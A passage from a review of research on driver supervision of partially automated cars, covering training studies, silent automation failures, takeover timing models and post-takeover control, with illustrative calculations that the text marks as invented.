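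Teaching drivers the limits of these systems is more promising, at least for improving their knowledge. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of training for 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. One group read owners' manuals, another read a short illustrated guide on a tablet, and the third practised eight difficult situations in a simulator, including a stationary vehicle, a motorcycle and faded lane markings.

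All three groups learned a lot. Scores on multiple-choice questions rose by 49 percentage points among those who read the manuals. The tablet group's scores rose by 18 points more than that, but about a week later the advantage was no longer reliable. Surprisingly, simulator practice worked no better than reading, even though it was the only training that let people experience the failures. The test may have favoured readers because it consisted of written questions.

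On a real road, the tablet group switched on the two systems about 1.4 times as often as the manual group. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as safer engagement. The drivers may have been sensibly switching the systems off in unsuitable places and back on afterwards, or they may simply have had more confidence in them. The drive included no staged errors, so it cannot show whether better knowledge helped drivers notice them.

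Knowledge may also fade. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers gradually forgot limits they never encountered. This is a particular problem for training about display errors, because the errors are so rare. Even fresh knowledge may not always be enough. Drivers in the Volvo class had learned about the limits between a day and two weeks earlier, but half an hour of good driving by the car seems to have persuaded some of them that it could do more than they had been taught.

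The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026), a Virginia Tech pilot study, explains that formal instruction gives people a better understanding than trial and error, but that drivers prefer trial and error. It proposes offering the instruction in the car when the driver wants to learn, and notes that nobody knew whether drivers would use it.

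*Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025), a report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, describes a study in which people drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E over a 107-mile route using its Level 2 system. The researchers left training materials in the car but didn't tell anyone to use them. Everyone had a simple flip-book on the passenger seat. Half could also watch a video while parked, and the other half received invitations along the route to play short interactive lessons.

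More than 80% of people offered the interactive lessons completed most or all of them, and the majority appeared to pay attention. They were more likely to report using the lessons than the video or the flip-book. Drivers in earlier focus groups had rejected the idea of a demonstration by dealership staff, so lessons given by the car may reach people who would not attend a class.

The 80% figure is probably optimistic. The participants knew they were in a study and believed they were driving a prototype, which may have made them more curious than an owner driving to work. Greatbatch and colleagues also chose a route with light traffic and set the lessons to begin on straight stretches without merging vehicles. On an ordinary journey, the car would have to identify such moments itself, or the lessons could become another distraction. The researchers did not test whether the lessons improved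 participants' supervision.

A short lesson that reaches many drivers could reduce missed display errors more than a thorough course that reaches few. Suppose that untrained drivers miss 30% of display errors. A thorough course that halves this to 15%, but reaches only one driver in 20, would lower the overall rate to about 29%. A short lesson that lowers it only to 24%, but reaches 80% of drivers, would bring the overall rate down to about 25%. These figures are invented, and a real comparison would require measuring how well drivers catch display errors after each kind of training.

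### Road hazards and wrong displays

The main experiments on these factors differ in what went wrong and what the researchers measured.

| Factor | Study and setting | What went wrong | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation | Volvo employees, partial automation, test track | The car did not avoid an obstacle | Responding, with interviews about noticing |
| Trust after an error | Russell and colleagues, Level 2, test track | The car left its lane, or a slow vehicle appeared | Watching the road, responding and trust |
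| Time on task | Rice University, Level 2, simulator | Stopped cars stuck out into the lane | Noticing |
| Experience | IIHS, Level 2, public roads | Nothing staged | Disengagement |
| Experience | Mueller and colleagues, Level 2, public road | Nothing; another car carried a bear | Noticing |
| Other tasks | Russell and colleagues, Level 2, test track | As for trust | Watching the road and responding |
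| Training | Zhang and colleagues, cruise control and lane keeping, public road | Nothing staged | Knowledge and use of the systems |

None of these experiments deliberately showed drivers false information. The lane departure comes closest. A green symbol showed that the automation was on, and it presumably stayed lit as the car left the lane, since the car gave no alert.

The cyberattack experiments tested the effects of expectation, training and other tasks on drivers with faulty instruments, but most of the faults were obvious or the car announced them. No equivalent experiment appears to have tested the effects of time on task or experience with the system.

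In *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou (2024) varied what drivers expected and also gave them alerts that were actually wrong. Before driving, some participants watched videos of automated cars malfunctioning, while others watched videos of them avoiding hazards. All participants then played Tetris in a Level 3 simulator until the car asked them to take over. In one of the two drives, the car made one unnecessary request and failed to make one that was needed.

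That design could show whether a warning about failures helps drivers catch a missing request. However, the people who saw the malfunctions drove in fog and the others drove in sunshine, so the effects of expectation and visibility are hard to separate. Avetisyan and colleagues had also told everyone that requests might be false or missing. They used the data to build a model that predicts how drivers rated their own awareness, based on their eye movements, heart rate and other signals, but it does not predict whether drivers caught the errors.

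Studies of road hazards probably underestimate how much trust, expectation, time on task and training affect drivers' responses to misleading displays. An obstacle looks larger as the car approaches, so even a tired or trusting driver eventually has a strong visual cue. A missing icon doesn't become easier to notice, and an icon that has become false looks the same as it did when it was correct.

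## From noticing to taking control

A driver who suspects that the car has missed a pedestrian still has to work out what is wrong, choose a response and move a hand or foot while the car keeps going. A misleading display can slow any of these steps, but it probably does the most harm by delaying the initial suspicion.

### A time budget

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, towards a pedestrian 60 metres ahead whom the system has missed. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², the car needs about 12 metres to stop. It covers the other 48 metres in about 3.5 seconds, and the driver must start braking within that time:

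(60 − 13.9² / (2 × 8)) / 13.9 ≈ 3.5 seconds

Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) give a usual braking reaction time of 0.8 to 1.3 seconds for urgent and surprising events in manual driving (*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*). They also cite research by Young and colleagues in which drivers took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer when a partially automated car failed to respond to a braking vehicle. Adding the two ranges suggests that a supervising driver would start braking after 1.8 to 2.8 seconds. The table adds the delay caused by the display to the midpoint, 2.3 seconds.

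| Delay caused by the display | Driver starts braking after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 s | The car stops 16 m short of the pedestrian |
| 1 s | 3.3 s | The car stops 2 m short |
| 1.5 s | 3.8 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h |
| 2 s | 4.3 s | The car hits the pedestrian at 49 km/h |

A one-second delay uses up nearly all the spare distance, and a two-second delay leads to a collision at almost full speed. A driver at the slow end of the range, who needs 2.8 seconds, would hit the pedestrian after a delay of only one second. Real brakes also take a moment to build up force, so the longest delay that still avoids a collision is slightly shorter in practice.

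A display could easily delay the driver by a second. The driver might mistake a box around a nearby cyclist for one around the pedestrian, or look down at the instrument panel to check whether the car has detected anyone.

### Choosing what to do

The driver can respond to a pedestrian in the road without knowing why the display is wrong. Braking is usually the safest choice, since it slows the car whatever the system was about to do. Switching the system off with a button gives the driver control but may hardly slow the car.

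Steering around a hazard becomes more attractive than braking at higher speeds. If the car can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s², it needs about one second to move two metres to the side. At 50 km/h it travels 14 metres in that time, slightly more than the 12 metres it needs to stop. At 100 km/h it travels 28 metres but needs 48 metres to stop. But steering works only if the space beside the hazard is free, and a driver who has just looked up may not know whether it is.

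People simplify such choices when time is short. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, had drivers in a simulator respond to an automated car's suggestions about routes, overtaking and avoiding collisions. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds to decide, their choices were close to the best ones, judged by how much survey participants valued each outcome. With less time, they tended to choose the cautious option, such as avoiding a possible collision, whatever the car suggested. This habit would protect a driver whose display shows an empty road when a pedestrian is on it, but it would endanger a driver who swerved to avoid a displayed obstacle that did not exist.

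### Evidence that builds up until the driver acts

Drivers seldom go from no suspicion to certainty in an instant. Evidence-accumulation models treat a decision as a running total that rises as evidence comes in, and the person acts when the total reaches a boundary. Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Move*, give a common form:

dD = v dt + σ dW

Here D is the evidence so far and dD is its change over a short time dt. The drift, v, is how strongly the current scene supports acting, and σ dW is random noise. The models may also add a fixed time for seeing and moving. A cautious driver has a higher boundary, which is like a stricter criterion in signal detection but applies to evidence gathered over time.

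Bontje and colleagues reviewed 28 publications that apply evidence accumulation models to traffic. Several comparisons suggest that these models describe the timing of responses better than a fixed delay or a threshold on the evidence at each moment, although they did not always outperform other kinds of model. Most of the publications did not test their models on new data, and 23 of the 28 share an author with the review. The review does not cover drivers taking over from automation.

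Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, extended one of these models to adaptive cruise control (Level 1) that silently fails to brake. The main evidence is looming, the rate at which the image of the car in front grows relative to its size. This is roughly the closing speed divided by the gap. The total, A, changes as follows:

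dA/dt = k × (actual looming − expected looming) − m + noise

The driver brakes when A reaches 1. The gain k describes how strongly the driver responds to unexpected looming, and m covers all other evidence, with evidence against braking counted as positive.

In a simulator study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, drivers braked later with adaptive cruise control than with ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed. They braked sooner when the car in front slowed more sharply. The researchers tested two explanations for the delay. Drivers may expect the system to brake, and so discount the looming that would occur even if it were working, or supervising may make them less alert, which lowers k. Models based on each explanation fitted the results, but the expectation model could predict average reaction times without changing the values fitted to ordinary cruise control. Before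 fitting, the models had predicted slower reactions than the drivers showed.

The same equation can illustrate how a reassuring display might affect the driver approaching the pedestrian. The table uses the researchers' initial values for k and ignores noise. It also uses an invented value of 0.5 for m to represent the reassuring display.

| Driver | k | m | Braking starts after |
|---|---|---|---|
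| Alert | 2.7 | 0 | 1.3 s |
| Alert, with a reassuring display | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.4 s |
| Less alert | 1.1 | 0 | 2.6 s |
| Less alert, with a reassuring display | 1.1 | 0.5 | About 4 s |

Either problem alone leaves time to stop, but the two together do not. The researchers set k using drivers who were following cars, so these times are not predictions for pedestrians. One pedestrian-crossing study that Bontje and colleagues review has already treated a display as evidence, with a signal on the outside of an approaching car adding a fixed amount to the evidence for crossing.

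Steering experiments also give some support to accumulation. In *Threshold versus Accumulator Frameworks of Manual Steering and Automation Takeover Initiation*, Goodridge, Billington and colleagues (2021) exposed 50 drivers to silent failures of varying severity. When the error grew faster, drivers responded sooner but at a larger error. Drivers who reacted immediately at a fixed error would not show this pattern. But drivers who needed a fixed time to move after reaching that error would also end up further off course in a fast drift, so the pattern does not by itself rule out thresholds.

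A rival account gives thresholds a larger role. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the simulated driver makes a new plan when events become surprising enough. The model matched human braking times behind another vehicle only if the simulated driver could not perceive looming below a certain level. Real drivers may well start accumulating looming as evidence only once they can perceive it.

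### How drivers time their takeovers in silent failures

Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, measured how the severity of a failure affects when drivers take over. Twenty people supervised a simulated car steering itself round a bend at about 29 km/h. The car began to turn too much or too little without warning, and drivers took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. In half the trials, they also counted target letters that they heard.

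The researchers fitted a statistical regression rather than an accumulation model. For each extra second drivers had before the car would leave the road, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond, which left them 0.36 seconds more after responding. The table applies the researchers' average equation to three failures, for drivers not doing the letter task.

| Time until the car would leave the road | Driver takes over after | Time left |
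|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.95 s | 1.05 s |
| 4 s | 2.23 s | 1.77 s |
| 8 s | 4.79 s | 3.21 s |

Drivers' reaction times varied, and so did the safety margin at which they took control. Mole and colleagues say that the accumulation of evidence over time could explain this, because a small steering error that lasts a long time adds up to as much evidence as a large, brief one.

The drivers left the road in only nine trials. But their responses varied a lot, and more from trial to trial for the same driver than between drivers. The researchers used this variation to predict how often a driver would take over with less than half a second to spare, which they considered too late. With two seconds available, this happened in 1.3% of simulated failures, or 4.4% with the letter task.

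These rates are probably too low for real roads, since the participants experienced many failures and had little else to look at. Mole and colleagues therefore added a one-second delay to their model, based on research showing that people respond about a second later to their first unexpected takeover request. With this delay, the car left its lane in more than 75% of failures on both a rural bend and a motorway bend. A display that delayed the driver's suspicion by one second would have the same effect in this model.

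*Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites a study in which participants did similarly poorly, with 75% failing to keep the car in its lane when the automation switched off without warning.

### A partially automated car that crosses the centre line

Paula and colleagues based their simulator study on test drives in which a Volkswagen and a Tesla crossed the centre line on tight bends. They recruited 32 people aged 24 to 46, half of them experienced with driver assistance. After almost nine kilometres of faultless Level 2 driving, the simulated car ran wide on a bend as another vehicle approached. The instrument panel still showed "Autopilot active", and no warning appeared until about a third of a second after the car crossed the line.

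One driver was already steering, but the other 31 all crossed into the oncoming lane and stayed there for an average of 1.9 seconds, or about 40 metres. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said they had realised they needed to act when the car was near or crossing the centre line. By the time the warning came, they had already noticed the failure by comparing the car's path with the road.

Twenty-nine of the 31 drivers had their hands on or between their knees. On average, drivers took 0.37 seconds to begin moving their hands, another 0.44 seconds to reach the wheel and start steering, and another 0.65 seconds to reach their maximum steering angle. Paula and colleagues report a total range of 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for manual driving. That range combines confidence intervals for averages, so individual drivers would vary more widely. Experience with driver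 assistance made no reliable difference.

The measured time also starts at the centre line. Drivers could have avoided much of the danger by noticing the drift half a second earlier, but none did. These drivers had no other task, so the study shows that even fairly attentive people can act too late when they wait for clear evidence of a failure.

### A false alarm, an explained request and a silent drift

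The German inspection company DEKRA and Dresden University of Technology tested wrong and missing warnings on a track. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) describes a study of 49 people who believed the car was highly automated (Level 3), while a safety driver in the passenger seat secretly steered it with a joystick. The participants could read or answer emails, so they were not supervising drivers.

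After several uneventful laps, some participants received a takeover request for no apparent reason. The others also saw the message "sensor malfunction" as an explanation. When the instruction was clear, people took an average of 5.1 seconds to put their hands on the wheel and be ready to drive. Four people did not try to take over, apparently after receiving a request.

A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane while the display showed no warning. Nobody took over safely in time. Six people acted a little late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 acted too late or not at all. DEKRA does not say what happened to the other three. The participants had already experienced a takeover request, and those given the false alarm had gone from looking at the traffic and the controls 35% of the time to about 44%, but this was not enough to catch a slow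 drift.

An earlier experiment by the same institutions included a group closer to supervising drivers. DEKRA's *Multitasking Has Its Limits* (2022) reports that 36 people rode in a car driving itself at up to 50 km/h. Some only had to monitor it, while others did a visual task on a tablet. All of them took over successfully after a false alarm, but many failed to do so when the car made a mistake without warning.

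| Group | Failed takeovers after a silent error, depending on the error |
|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 24% to 61% |
| Tablet task | 58% to 89% |

Among drivers who were only monitoring, more than 60% failed when the car drove over the line at a stop sign and more than 30% failed when it drifted. The remaining error, a sudden swerve around a nonexistent obstacle, must therefore have had the 24% failure rate. Drivers could feel the swerve at once, but at the stop line they had to notice that the car was not slowing down. Sebastian Pannasch, an engineering psychologist on the project, concludes in TU Dresden's *Automated driving* (2022) that monitoring the car does not guarantee a correct takeover.

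The tablet results agree with research by DGUV, the German statutory accident insurers' association, which found that other tasks affect takeover safety most when drivers have to recognise that they need to take over without being asked.

### Response times on real roads

*How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, by Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, summarises recent road studies in which a hidden human drove the car. Participants responded to takeover requests faster on the road than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. But they took longer, at least 15 seconds, to look at the road ahead as much as they normally did in manual driving.

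Simulators may therefore exaggerate how long people take to respond to a request to take over. Silent failures on the road remain just as worrying, because studies of requests do not measure how long drivers take to notice on their own that they need to take over.

### Why reaction time alone is a poor measure

A slow response can be safer than a fast one. In the regression by Mole and colleagues, a driver with four seconds available responds more than a second later than a driver with two, but still has more time left after responding. The time or distance remaining before a collision is therefore a better guide to safety than response time.

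Reaction times from different experiments are also hard to compare, because the researchers start and stop the clock at different points.

| Study | Automation and setting | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mole and colleagues | Supervised automated steering, simulator | The steering error begins | The driver pulls a paddle |
| Paula and colleagues | Level 2, simulator | The car reaches the centre line | The driver has turned the wheel as far as they will |
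| DEKRA, 2024 | Supposedly Level 3, test track | The car asks the driver to take over | The driver is ready with hands on the wheel |

The starting point is even harder to choose when a display is wrong, because it may have been wrong for a minute before the error mattered, and ignoring it during that minute may have done the driver no harm.

Average reaction times can also leave out the drivers who did worst. A driver who never takes over has no reaction time, so a display that stopped slow drivers from responding at all could appear to make drivers faster. Researchers should report how many drivers failed to respond, and preferably the full distribution of reaction times.

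### Control after the takeover

A driver who grabs the wheel quickly may still steer badly. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, 2024) cite research in which some interfaces made drivers react faster but drive worse. They analysed 704 takeovers in a Level 3 simulator, where 58 drivers played a puzzle game on a phone until the car asked them to take over.

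The amount drivers looked away from the road steadied within about two seconds, but their steering took about eight seconds and their speed eight to ten. At 50 km/h, a car travels 110 to 140 metres in eight to ten seconds. Some of the unsteadiness was probably deliberate, since the drivers had to change lanes, watch for pedestrians or park. The analysis covered only about the first 12 seconds, so it would have missed slower changes.

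Drivers who take over late need to steer more sharply. In the experiment by Mole and colleagues, drivers turned the wheel about 80% further when they had half as much time left before the car would leave the road. Drivers who were also listening for letters took over later, which left them less room for error, and they turned the wheel about 12% less for the same time left.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, argue that reaction time and having eyes on the road only weakly predict how well a driver controls the car in the first seconds after taking over. Their model predicts the driver's steering and pedal movements from errors in judging distance, sensitivity to approaching objects and delay in acting. It updates its estimates of all three as the driver moves the controls. In a study with 41 drivers,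 it identified more of the hazardous takeovers than versions that did not adapt, and identified them earlier. A car could use such predictions to help a struggling driver, though it would have to avoid working against a driver who had seen something the car had not detected.

The driver also needs to know whether the system will come back on. The assistance in Paula and colleagues' simulator, like the Volkswagen system it imitated, resumed automatically once the car was centred in its lane and the driver had stopped steering and using the pedals. A driver who had just corrected an error could soon be supervising the system again without having chosen to.

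### Unnecessary takeovers

Drivers sometimes take over from a system that was working properly. This can be harmless, but braking hard for a false warning could cause a rear-end collision, and the driver may control the car less steadily for several seconds. Drivers in the 2024 DEKRA study watched the road more after a false alarm, which might help them catch a later failure. However, false alarms can also make drivers less likely to comply with later requests.

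An unrequested takeover can be reasonable. Bazilinskyy and colleagues had eight professional driving assessors use a simulated Level 3 system in real Dutch traffic jams. The assessors received 88 takeover requests and also took over 43 times without one. Some did so when the car left a large gap in front, which can hold up other traffic, and they also had to take over to leave the motorway. Counting every unrequested takeover as a false alarm would misjudge these drivers. A better test is whether the takeover was reasonable given what the driver could see.

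Drivers can also prepare before they decide whether to take over. Putting their hands on the wheel as soon as they suspect a problem would save most of the 0.44 seconds that Paula and colleagues measured, in which a car travels about six metres at 50 km/h. Braking gently, at 2 m/s², for one second while deciding would shorten the eventual stop by another four metres. Neither response does much harm if the suspicion is wrong.

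### Noticing without acting

In a second test, Paula and colleagues gave the same 32 drivers a false collision warning. The simulated car wrongly identified a turning vehicle as an obstacle in its path. It sounded an alarm, showed a warning on the windscreen and braked hard with a lorry behind it. The driver could cancel the braking only by pressing the accelerator.

| Response before the car stopped | Drivers |
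|---|---|
| Pressed the accelerator | 7 |
| Put a foot on the accelerator but did not press it | 9 |
| Pressed the brake | 7 |
| Did not move their foot | 9 |

Only two drivers said they had not recognised any need to intervene. Most of the others had trouble knowing what to do or were reluctant to do it. Half the drivers had read instructions on cancelling the braking, but they were no more likely than the rest to press the accelerator. Of the seven who did, five hesitated first.

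They had reason to hesitate. A driver who sees a collision warning and feels the car brake has two signs of danger, although both may come from the same mistaken detection. Accelerating would be dangerous if the warning were correct. To override the braking, the driver has to look at the road and decide that the car is wrong while a lorry approaches from behind.

Other drivers do nothing because the car still seems to be driving properly. In the cyberattack experiment by Payre and colleagues, most drivers left the car in control after the ransom message appeared, and it continued to drive correctly. Some drivers in the Volvo experiment also decided to wait, but they crashed. A driver watching the car hold its speed might have found it hard to tell the two situations apart.
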